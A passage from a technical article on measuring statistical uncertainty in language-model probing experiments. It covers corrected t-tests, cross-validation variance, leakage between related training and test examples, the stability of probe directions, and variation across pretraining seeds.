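With more splits, the uncorrected figure approaches zero, while the corrected one levels off at 0.42 points because reshuffling eventually tests every sentence in the dataset but can't add new ones. That limit is the test sampling error of a 90% accuracy on 5,000 items, $0.30/\sqrt{5000}$. For ten splits, the 95% interval is the corrected standard error times 2.26, or about ±1.1 points. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because ten scores give only a rough estimate of $s$.

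Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by drawing 500 small datasets from a letter-recognition collection of 20,000 examples and testing hypotheses they knew to be true. A valid test at the 10% level should reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected far more often, while the corrected test's rejection rate was close to 10% or slightly below. Using more than 15 splits added little ability to detect real differences. The correction can still err in either direction when the choice of training examples matters a lot, because the approximation doesn't account for that effect.

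### Cross-validation

In $k$-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into $k$ equal folds and tests on each fold in turn, using a probe trained on the others. Each example is used for testing exactly once, so the test sets don't overlap, but the training sets do. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, and each test fold is also part of the training data for the other four probes.

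Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can recover the variance of the average from the cross-validation errors without bias for every possible data distribution. Their argument starts from the errors $e_1,\dots,e_n$ on the $n$ examples, which have a common mean $\mu$. If each fold has $m$ examples, the variance of the average error is

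$$\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\gamma$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single error. Two errors in the same fold have covariance $\omega$ because the same probe made both predictions. Two errors in different folds have covariance $\gamma$ because the probes' training data overlap.

Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products $e_ie_j$. The expected value of such a product is the covariance of the two errors plus $\mu^2$. To match $\theta$, the weights on the three kinds of product must be $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These add up to 1, but the weights must add up to 0 to cancel $\mu^2$, so no unbiased estimator exists. Repeating the procedure with new folds doesn't help, because it reuses the same examples.

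The theorem does not rule out approximations that work well in particular cases, so the size of the covariances matters in practice. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 inputs. On clean data, $\gamma$ mattered in small samples but little in large ones. On data with outliers, it contributed about as much as $\sigma^2$ even with 20 examples per fitted parameter. A linear probe on 2,048-dimensional activations with 4,000 training sentences has only about two examples per parameter, although a penalty on the weights makes it more stable than this ratio suggests.

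Researchers can also apply the Nadeau and Bengio formula to fold scores, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large for five folds. The formula assumes overlapping test sets, which folds don't have, so using it here is a cautious convention. The uncorrected formula is about right for folds if the probe hardly depends on which examples it learns from. If the dependence is strong, researchers can't tell from a single dataset how wrong the uncorrected formula is.

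### Related examples on both sides of a split

Random splitting also assumes the examples are independent. Many probing datasets contain minimal pairs, two texts that differ in a small part and have opposite labels. Others have several questions about one person, several forms of one word or several sentences from one document. A random split divides some of these related examples between the training and test sets, so the test partly measures how well the probe has memorized its training examples. This is called leakage. It shifts the average score instead of adding scatter around it, so using more splits doesn't reduce it and the error bars don't show it.

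*ScientistQA*, a dataset for detecting false answers from language models, has several questions about each scientist. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests exact perturbation, which is the paper's main detection method, and a probe with hidden layers on this dataset. For both methods, it compares random splits with splits that keep all questions about a scientist in either the training set or the test set.

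| Model and method | AUC, split by person | AUC, random split |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, probe with hidden layers | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama, exact perturbation | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral, probe with hidden layers | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, exact perturbation | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen, probe with hidden layers | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen, exact perturbation | 0.861 | 0.887 |

Compared with the split by person, the random split raised the probe's AUC by 0.14 to 0.19 and the other method's by less than 0.03. On Mistral, this changed which method scored higher. Leakage may not account for the whole difference, because the split by person averaged over folds while the random split used a single test set, though this was true for both methods.

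With minimal pairs, leakage can raise or lower a probe's score. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrected two such errors in an earlier version of the paper. The data were pairs of replies to the same request, and a person had preferred one reply in each pair. The first probe, which scored 84.5%, used the difference between the two replies' activations. Each pair gave two rows, the difference and its negative, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. If a linear probe without a bias term classifies one of these rows correctly, it also classifies the other correctly.

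The second probe labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in training. Partners share a conversation but have opposite labels, so a probe that has memorized features of the conversation gives the test reply its partner's label, which is wrong. The second probe scored 21.75%, and Kirin at first took the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. When Kirin kept both replies in a pair on the same side of the split, the probes scored 61.5% and 54.9%. The corrected experiment also used more data, so the split may not explain the whole change. Yen's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when paired examples were split at random and 0.56 when pairs were kept together.

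The remedy is to split by group. The researcher labels each example with its group, such as its pair or document, assigns whole groups to training or testing, and checks that no group appears on both sides. In *Learning to Read Out*, for instance, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept prompts with the same noun or pair of names in one fold for most of their probes. Some data can't be split this way without discarding examples. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) probes relations between two words, such as "leg" being part of "body", and assigns each word, with all its inflected forms, to one side. Pairs whose words fall on different sides have to be dropped.

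Standard errors should be computed with the same grouping as the data split. A companion paper by Kirin, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), keeps all answers to a question in the same split and resamples whole questions when computing confidence intervals. Resampling by group makes little difference if few groups have more than one member. In one of Yen's comparisons, 67 positive examples came from 63 people, and grouping by person changed the 95% interval for the AUC from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

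Overlap between training and test examples does not always inflate accuracy. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studies whether models recognize a name written in two scripts. For 76 of its 120 test names, the non-matching name used as a distractor also appeared in the training data. Accuracy on the non-matching pairs was 99.1% or 100% with this overlap, depending on the language of the prompt, and 100% without it. The overlap did not raise these scores, but accuracy without it was already at the maximum, so the result is little evidence about harder tasks.

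The right group of examples to hold out depends on the claim being tested. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probes how models assign responsibility and blame in two datasets. For the first, it holds out all stories of one scenario type at a time to measure performance on an unfamiliar type of scenario. For the second, it uses ten random folds, which measure performance on more examples like those in training. A difference between the two scores could come from the datasets or from the splits.

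### How dependent splits push accuracy below 50%

A split can also produce scores below chance when no two examples are closely related. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (AI Alignment Forum), Marks (2024) probed LLaMA-2-13B for combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two properties holds. In the comments, Marks described a control experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, using 3,000 true and false statements about cities, 80% of them for training. Some accuracies were below 50%, and a commenter asked why, since a probe with nothing to learn should do about as well as guessing.

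Marks suggested that the probe had picked up accidental patterns, such as a surplus of true statements about India in the training set. If the full dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements about India, that surplus leaves more false than true ones in the test set. The two sets are therefore not independent, even though they come from the same population.

The effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that ten statements mention India, five true and five false, with eight in the training set and two in the test set. The probe learns only to give statements about India the label that most of them had in training.

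- With probability 2/9, both test statements are true. The training set then has three true and five false statements, so the probe answers "false" and gets both wrong.
- With probability 2/9, both test statements are false, and the probe again gets both wrong.
- With probability 5/9, the test set has one of each, and the probe gets one right whichever answer it gives.

The expected accuracy is $\frac{5}{9}\times\frac{1}{2}$, or about 28%. With 100 statements about India it would be about 42%, and with 1,000 about 47.5%, so the effect matters mainly for small groups. The extreme case is leaving out one example at a time from a dataset with equal classes. The left-out example's class is then always the rarer one in training, so a probe that predicts the more common class scores 0%.

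One commenter proposed drawing both the training and the test set from the full dataset with replacement. This removes the negative dependence, but it allows the same statement to appear in both sets. Keeping all statements about a country in the same set avoids the problem without this overlap, because a probe that learns a pattern specific to India is then not tested on India. An accuracy well below 50% is therefore a reason to inspect the split before trying to explain the result by the network.

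### When accuracy is stable but the direction is not

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and some studies interpret the direction itself. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral categories, such as care and fairness, and compared the angles between their directions. Each category had 32 training pairs and 8 test pairs, each made up of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. A probe on the 2,048-dimensional activations of OLMo-2 1B therefore had 2,049 parameters fitted to only 64 sentences.

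Reblitz-Richardson used a bootstrap to check how much each direction depended on the training pairs. For each category and layer, this meant drawing 32 pairs from the training set with replacement, so that some pairs could appear several times and others not at all, and retraining the probe on them. Reblitz-Richardson repeated this 200 times and computed the cosine between each new direction and the one from the full training set. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Reblitz-Richardson counted a direction as stable if the average cosine was above 0.8, which is the cosine of an angle of about 37 degrees.

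In layers 0 to 5, the average cosine was mostly between 0.74 and 0.80. In layers 6 to 15, it was above 0.80 for every category except authority at layer 8, where it was 0.792. The authority probe still had 100% test accuracy at all 16 layers. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, 110 of 192 combinations of category and layer passed the 0.80 threshold, and the rest were between 0.72 and 0.80.

A probe's direction can change while its accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls. Suppose that two classes are centered 4 units on either side of a boundary, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction. A probe that points straight from one center to the other is right 99.997% of the time. If the probe tilts by 37 degrees, each center is 3.2 units from the probe's boundary instead of 4, and accuracy falls only to 99.93%.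 Two probes that tilt by 37 degrees in opposite directions have the same accuracy, but the cosine between them is only 0.28. If the centers were 1 unit from the boundary, the same tilt would lower accuracy from 84% to 79%, so accuracy is least sensitive to changes in direction when the task is easy.

Small test sets also make changes hard to detect. Eight pairs make 16 test sentences, and as Reblitz-Richardson notes, the 95% interval for a score of 16 out of 16 has a lower limit of about 79%. If the probe tends to get both sentences of a pair right or both wrong, the effective sample size is closer to eight and the lower limit is closer to 63%.

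The bootstrap probably overstates how stable the directions would be with new data, since all 200 resamples come from the same 32 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions for the 7B model from 30 short stories that other researchers had written about the same six categories. In every category, the cosine with the original direction was between 0.07 and 0.21, far below the bootstrap values. The new sample may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison also used only five stories per category, a different style of text and the difference between class averages instead of trained probes. The result still suggests that a bootstrap cosine above 0.8 describes stability within one dataset.

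A probe's direction can also depend on the probe seed when its accuracy doesn't. In an early analysis of 37 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson did not fix the seed, and the average cosine between categories jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38. Fixing the seed removed the jumps and didn't change the accuracy curve. Researchers who interpret angles between probes, or who use a probe's direction to alter a model's behaviour, therefore need to measure how much the direction itself varies.

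### Standard, random and biased splits

Many datasets come with a standard split, which lets researchers compare results on the same test items. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, argued that a single split is a poor basis for ranking systems. They retrained six taggers, programs that label words with their parts of speech, on newspaper text. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger beat LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22%, a statistically significant difference. Across 20 random splits, after correction for multiple tests, Stanford was significantly better in only one. On a re-annotated version of the text, it was significantly better in none and scored lower in 14. They suspect that years of competition on one test set favoured systems that suited it, and they recommend testing on many random splits.

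Accuracies were also slightly higher on the random splits. Gorman and Bedrick think this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document and only once in the test set, whereas a random split would spread that document's sentences across the training and test sets. Part of the gain thus comes from this overlap, which grouping sentences by document would remove.

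Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, replied that scores from random splits overestimate performance on new text. They compared several kinds of split with fresh samples from similar sources on seven tasks. Two of the tasks used logistic regression probes on BERT, one to identify a word that a sentence contains and the other to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The scores below are the share of a guessing baseline's errors that the probe removed, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

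| Test set | What the score measures | Word content | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | Performance on one fixed test set | 0.520 | 0.800 |
| Random splits | Performance on more text from the same collection | 0.527 | 0.808 |
| Split by length | Performance on sentences longer than any in training | 0.232 | 0.695 |
| Adversarial splits | Performance on sentences chosen to differ from the training set | 0.250 | 0.706 |
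| New samples | Performance on sentences from other books | 0.279 | 0.450 |

Søgaard and colleagues made the adversarial splits by picking a random sentence and using its nearest neighbours as the test set, which left a whole region of the data out of training. If guessing gives 50% on the swapped-word task, the drop from 0.808 to 0.450 is a fall in accuracy from about 90% to 73%. This fall is far larger than any standard error from repeated random splits would lead one to expect.

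Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets, or biased splits where these are not available. The probing results only partly support using biased splits. These splits slightly underestimated accuracy on the new samples for word content, but still greatly overestimated it for swapped words. A split by length measures how well a probe handles long sentences, but new text may differ in other ways. The new samples came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly much older than the novels in the training data, so some of the drop in accuracy on them may reflect changes in the language.

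Random splits by group, with the corrected variance, are a reasonable way to test what a checkpoint encodes in a given kind of text. Testing whether a monitor will work on next year's messages requires test messages from a later period than the training data. The choice of split can also affect comparisons between methods. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from their part-of-speech tagger, its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but its score on the new sample rose from 0.927 to 0.930.

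## Variation from the pretraining seed

Measuring how much a probe's accuracy depends on the pretraining seed requires several networks that differ only in their seed. Few researchers can afford to train them, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of public collections of small models. In these collections, probes for common linguistic properties are about equally accurate on every checkpoint, but the directions the probes find differ a lot between checkpoints, as do some properties such as gender bias.

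### Collections of models that differ only by seed

The MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues trained, are the collection with the most runs of a single model. Each copy has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations and took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips. The collection also includes 28 checkpoints saved during training for each of five runs.

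Unlike BERT, which fills in missing words, most current language models predict the next token. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar collection for next-token models. It adds nine new seeds to the original run at each of five Pythia sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), giving ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes both the sequences and their order. Six further runs at 160 million parameters separate the seed's two effects, with three changing only the data and three changing only the initial weights.

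Two newer collections reach a billion parameters. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets with three seeds each. Only the largest size has three complete runs, because the second and third runs of the smaller models stop after a quarter of the training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) trained ten models that differ only in their initial weights and ten that differ only in data order.

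| Released by | Models | Runs of each model | What the seed changes | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT-base | 25 | Initial weights and data order | 0.78 to 1.39 times the observed value |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Five sizes, 14M to 410M | 10 | Initial weights and batch contents | 0.69 to 1.83 times |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1B | 10 and 10 | Weights in one set, data order in the other | 0.69 to 1.83 times |
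| Magnusson and colleagues | 1B, 25 datasets | 3 | Initial weights and data order | 0.52 to 6.3 times |

The last column shows how precisely a researcher could estimate the variance component for the pretraining seed by running a probe on every checkpoint, assuming that results are normally distributed across seeds. Pooling the 25 datasets in the last row could give a better estimate. If the seed variance is the same for all of them, the interval shrinks to between 0.84 and 1.24 times the observed value.

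Magnusson and colleagues report that the standard deviation between their 1B runs was as high as 2 percentage points on some benchmarks and datasets. That figure is the largest of many noisy estimates. Even if the true standard deviation were 1 point for every dataset, the largest of 25 estimates from three runs each would typically be close to 2 points.

### A bias measure that depended mostly on the checkpoint

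Sellam and colleagues obtained the earlier gender-bias figures by training a two-layer classifier on frozen BERT activations to predict whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on 720 sentences about 60 occupations, with male, female or neutral pronouns, and scored how much its answers for each occupation depended on the pronoun's gender. They then correlated the 60 scores with official US statistics on the number of men and women in each occupation. A correlation near 1 means that the classifier's gender bias closely follows the real imbalance between occupations.

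Each of the 25 checkpoints had five classifiers, which differed only in their probe seed. The five correlations were averaged for each checkpoint, and these averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. When random sets of five were drawn from all 125 classifiers, regardless of checkpoint, the averages of the sets had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

These two figures are enough to solve for the two variance components. An average over five classifiers from one checkpoint contains all of the pretraining variance and a fifth of the probe-seed variance. An average over five classifiers from the pool contains a fifth of both:

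$$\sigma^2_{\text{pretrain}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{probe}}}{5} = 0.11^2, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pretrain}} + \sigma^2_{\text{probe}}}{5} = 0.05^2$$

Multiplying the second equation by 5 gives a total variance of 0.0125 for a single classifier. Subtracting the first equation leaves 0.0004, which is four fifths of the probe-seed variance. The probe-seed variance is therefore 0.0005, and the pretraining-seed variance is 0.0120, or 96% of the total.

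The published figures are rounded to two decimal places, so they are consistent with any share from about two thirds upwards. A follow-up experiment suggests that the true share is below 96%. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 classifiers instead of five on each of five checkpoints, and the averages for four of the checkpoints moved closer together. If the share were 96%, the standard deviation over probe seeds would be about 0.02, so the five-run averages would already have been accurate to about 0.01 and could hardly have moved. The fifth checkpoint still differed from the other four, with an average correlation of 0.571 compared with 0.368 for one of them.

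All of these classifiers were tested on the same 60 occupations, which limits what we can conclude from the 0.11. A correlation of 0.45 from 60 points has a standard error of about 0.10. Some of this error is common to all checkpoints, but the rest may come from how each checkpoint treats these particular occupations. That would inflate the spread between checkpoints, much as borderline test items inflated the spread over seeds in Jordan's experiments. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own collection, where three measures of gender bias varied widely across seeds. They attribute this more to small benchmarks and poor test items than to real differences between the models.

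Accuracy on the same pronoun task varied much less, averaging 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Jordan's shortcut for two-class tasks would predict a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from borderline items alone, so the variation in accuracy is not evidence that some checkpoints were better at the task. One likely reason accuracy varied less than the bias measure is that relying on stereotypes helps with sentences that fit them and hurts with sentences that don't, so two checkpoints can make different errors and still have the same accuracy. Variation from the pretraining seed therefore has to be measured separately for each quantity, even when the checkpoints, classifiers and test sentences are the same.

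### Probe scores in PolyPythias

The broadest study of probes across pretraining seeds is in *PolyPythias*. Its seven tasks are to label words with their part of speech, their grammatical relation to other words, their semantic type and the kind of name they belong to, to link mentions of the same person or thing, and to identify the sentiment and the topic of a text. For each token $x$, the probe reads a weighted sum of the activations at all $L$ layers:

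$$h(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, h_\ell(x)$$

Training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ together with the probe's own weights $\theta$. It minimizes the variational form of description length, the second of Voita and Titov's two versions:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{(x,y)}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma)$$

The first term is the length of the message needed to transmit the labels $y$ with the probe's help, and the second is the length needed to transmit the probe. $\beta$ is the distribution of probe weights after training, and $\gamma$ is a starting distribution that favours weights of zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero if they are identical and grows as they become more different, so a complicated probe takes a longer message to transmit.

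van der Wal and colleagues report three measures over the course of training. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The codelength ratio divides the description length by the length for the same network with random weights, and lower is better. The third measure treats the probe's weight vectors as spanning a subspace of activation space and computes the angles between the subspaces of two probes. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the angles are the arccosines of the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$. They run from 0° for directions that the subspaces share to 90° for perpendicular ones.

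Macro-F1 rose steeply between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then stayed level on most tasks except in the smallest models. The codelength ratio settled at around the same time. On tasks that depend on meaning, such as sentiment, it ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the 160M and 410M models than in the smaller ones. The angle between the subspaces of successive checkpoints was largest between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 and fell to around 20° by the end. These trajectories were nearly the same at all five model sizes, with average correlations between sizes of 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angles.

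van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations are similar across seeds. Their plots show the standard deviation over seeds as shading around each curve, without the numbers needed to compute a variance component. The angles do not bear on the conclusion, since they compare checkpoints within one run. The support comes from macro-F1 and description length, which show how well a probe can read a property, and not whether different seeds store it in the same way.

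The study also can't show the variance at any one layer, because each probe takes a mixture of all the layers as input. Suppose one seed represents sentiment most clearly at layer 5 and another at layer 7. Training would put more weight on layer 5 for the first seed and on layer 7 for the second, so the two scores could be equal even though a probe fixed at layer 5 would score lower on the second seed. Error bars for a layer-wise curve would require training a separate probe at each layer of each checkpoint.

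Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M-parameter model. On four benchmarks where every model did better than guessing, only these two runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. Statistics of their weights, such as average size and variance, also differed from those of the normal runs. When a statistical model sorted the checkpoints into five states, the other eight 410M runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped one state and later returned to an earlier one. The outliers departed from the usual order long before their benchmark scores dropped.

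These runs matter to anyone who has a single checkpoint, because it is impossible to tell from a typical run how bad the rare ones are. Two outliers in ten runs are also too few to establish how common outliers are at this size, since the 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 6% to 51%. The probe results are averages over all seeds, so it is unclear whether the outliers also scored unusually on the probes.

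### The same information in different directions

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of probe to compare seeds directly. The researchers probed five MultiBERTs runs on nine tasks: the seven above, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. To cover early training, they also trained their own models from the same five sets of initial weights, which brought the total to 290 checkpoints and 2,610 probes.

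Macro-F1 differed little between seeds, and so did the average depth at which the probes read each property, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues computed as the sum of the layer numbers weighted by $\alpha_\ell$. However, the subspaces were nearly perpendicular, with an angle always above 80° between probes for the same task at the same training step on different seeds. The angle was about 60° for runs that started from the same initial weights but trained on slightly different text. The initial weights thus seem to affect the directions more than small changes in the data do.

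Two checkpoints can encode the same information even when the angle between their probe directions is above 80°. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually within 5° of perpendicular. The numbering of a network's dimensions is also arbitrary, so renumbering them consistently throughout the network would leave its outputs unchanged but could turn the probe's direction by almost 90°. A probe trained on one seed will therefore generally fail on another. A researcher comparing seeds has to train a new probe on each checkpoint, and averaging the directions over seeds would be meaningless.

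A fairer test is to look for a mapping from one checkpoint's activations to the other's. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, trained invertible neural networks to do this for the MultiBERTs. Because these networks are invertible, the mapping can't discard information. They fed the same sentences to both checkpoints, mapped the first one's sentence vectors and measured the remaining distance to the second one's. The distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 between layers 7 and 12. After fine-tuning (training the whole network further on a particular task), it reached 0.12 in the deep layers, while the shallow layers stayed similar.

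These distances suggest that results from deep layers depend more on the seed. But the distances also depend on how large the activations are, so part of the rise may reflect a change of scale between layers. Scale is a bigger problem for another of their findings, that attention weights vary far less across seeds than activations do. Attention weights are shares between 0 and 1 that set how much a token draws on each of the others. The distances for attention weights were about a hundred times smaller, but attention weights and activations are not in the same units.

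In a stricter test, Ren and colleagues took two BERTs fine-tuned on the same task, replaced the final activations of the second with mapped activations from the first, and ran the second model's classifier on them. With a nonlinear mapping, accuracy was 76%, 74% and 86% on three tasks. With a linear mapping, it was 37%, 54% and 46%, close to chance. If the relation between two checkpoints is nonlinear, they could contain the same information while a linear probe succeeds on only one of them, because a nonlinear mapping can turn a straight boundary into a curved one.

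Linear maps worked better in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which used a learned linear map to transfer probes between language models from three different families. The probes kept most of their performance. This should be harder than transferring probes between seeds, because models from different families differ in much more than their seed. The poor results for BERT may therefore be partly due to the fine-tuning or to how the linear maps were fitted.

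The similarities between a network's layers also seem to be stable across pretraining seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained its models from three seeds for 10 billion tokens each and used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare every pair of layers within each model. CKA is high when inputs with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in the other, regardless of how the layers' dimensions are numbered. The pattern of which layers resembled each other was nearly the same for all three seeds. This fits the stable average depth in *Subspace Chronicles*, but neither result shows that a layer-wise curve peaks at exactly the same layer for every seed.

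### Stable averages and unstable details

In *PolyPythias*, models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar benchmark accuracy, but their answers to individual questions agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.5 between seeds at the end of training.

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each BERT checkpoint several times to isolate the effect of the pretraining seed. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two models from the same checkpoint gave the same answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for models from different checkpoints. The gap was wider on sentences designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, where agreement was 88.3% within a checkpoint and 81.9% between checkpoints. Accuracy on these sentences varied by nearly 20 points depending on the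 pretraining seed. The experiment changed the whole network, so it isn't direct evidence about probes, but it is a reason to remeasure variation from the pretraining seed when a probe is used on unfamiliar kinds of text.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differ between pretraining seeds. It computed the KL divergence between the predictions of five PolyPythias seeds of each size on 4,662 contexts. The models began with nearly uniform predictions. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions became much more alike as all of them learned how common each token is. The predictions then diverged until about step 2,000 as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest finished training about as far apart as they had started.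 All the models kept getting better at predicting text, even while their predictions diverged.

Predictions from different seeds agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart after training than before it. A probe for grammatical number might therefore give more consistent results across seeds than a probe for facts about obscure people. That is only a guess, because Fehlauer and colleagues compared outputs, and activations may hold information that doesn't appear in the outputs.

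### What a single checkpoint can support

Most large models exist as one checkpoint per training procedure. Researchers can make claims about that checkpoint and use it to show that the procedure can produce a network with some property. They need checkpoints from several pretraining seeds to estimate how often the property appears, how strong it is on average, and how much it varies between seeds.

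The difference matters when another team trains its own copy of the model. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, as assumed earlier for the tense probe, the true accuracies of two checkpoints would differ by at least 2.1 points about a third of the time, and by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty. It would not be surprising if the second team failed to reproduce a 3-point effect, even if both teams measured their own checkpoint perfectly.

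Even a widely used checkpoint can be unusual. The original BERT, on which thousands of papers relied, scored higher than all 25 MultiBERTs on a test of recognizing duplicate questions and lower than them on question answering. On one version of the question-answering test, the 95% interval for the MultiBERTs' advantage was 1.9 to 2.9 points. Chance may not be the only cause, because the MultiBERTs trained for twice as many steps, on data that only approximated the original. Sellam and colleagues recommend treating a lone checkpoint as a fixed baseline. A comparison with it can then show that a new training procedure beats that checkpoint on average, but not that it beats the procedure that produced the checkpoint.

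A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the procedure can use a variance from smaller models. They can run the same probe at a comparable depth on the ten 410M PolyPythias checkpoints, estimate the pretraining component as in the BERT example, and add it to the large model's interval as a stated assumption. It is hard to know whether this estimate is too large or too small. The outputs of larger models converged more across seeds, which suggests a smaller variance, but the only outlier runs occurred at the largest size. The correlations of up to 0.99 between sizes don't resolve this, because they describe how the scores changed during training and not how much they varied between seeds. The estimate is still a better guess than zero, which is the value implied by leaving the pretraining component out.

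If a probe works on models from several companies, the finding probably doesn't depend on one lucky pretraining seed. But the models also differ in architecture, data and size, so the spread in their probe accuracies can't serve as an estimate of the variance from the pretraining seed alone.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints do not replace new seeds

Many developers release checkpoints saved during a single run, but the last ten can't substitute for ten runs with different seeds. They share the same initial weights and almost all of the same training history, so they also share most of the run's deviation from the average. In *Subspace Chronicles*, probe subspaces moved by only 5° to 20° between successive checkpoints late in training, compared with more than 80° between seeds.

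Averaging over late checkpoints from one run removes only the fluctuations within that run. Suppose a tense probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between late checkpoints and 1.5 points between runs. Treating ten late checkpoints as independent would give a standard error of 0.06 points, but their average would still miss the training procedure's true mean across runs by about 1.5 points. The spread between late checkpoints also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the last checkpoints resemble one another even if a new run would differ greatly.

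Heineman and colleagues argue that neighbouring checkpoints are nevertheless a useful substitute for retraining. Benchmarks whose scores varied more among the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more across new initial weights ($R^2 = 0.82$) and new data orders ($R^2 = 0.86$). They therefore use the variation among late checkpoints, which requires no extra training, to judge which benchmarks are reliable.

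A high correlation means that the variation between seeds and the variation between neighbouring checkpoints rise and fall together, which is enough for ranking benchmarks by noise. An error bar also requires the two to be equal in size. If the variation between seeds were five times as large as the variation between checkpoints on every benchmark, $R^2$ would be 1, but intervals based on checkpoints would be five times too narrow. The study is also about benchmark scores, and probe accuracies may behave differently.

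Comparing late checkpoints can still rule out a claim with little compute. The final checkpoint of any new run would include the same kind of short-term fluctuation, so the variation within a run is roughly a minimum for the variation between runs. On one set of science questions, a 1B model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. If the difference between two layers changes sign from one late checkpoint to the next, it is too unstable to attribute to the training procedure, though even a difference that stays the same across all of them may disappear with a new seed.

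## Putting the sources of variation into one confidence interval

An error bar for a claim about a training procedure needs to cover variation from the pretraining seed, the probe seed, the training examples and the test items. Researchers who have rough values for these four variance components can combine them with a short formula. If they have probes from several checkpoints, they can estimate the total uncertainty by resampling the probes' predictions or fitting a statistical model to them.

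### The variance of an average

Suppose a researcher probes one layer of $M$ checkpoints, trains $K$ probes on each and tests every probe on the same $n$ items. The probes use $R$ different training samples, each for an equal share of the runs. In the additive model, the score of one probe on one item is

$$y = \mu + a_m + b_r + c_{mk} + d_i$$

where $a_m$ is the deviation due to checkpoint $m$, $b_r$ the deviation due to training sample $r$, $c_{mk}$ the deviation due to probe run $k$ on that checkpoint, and $d_i$ the deviation due to item $i$. The overall accuracy averages $M$ values of $a$, $R$ values of $b$, $MK$ values of $c$ and $n$ values of $d$. Dividing each variance by the number of values averaged and adding the results gives

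$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pretrain}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{probe}}}{MK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n}$$

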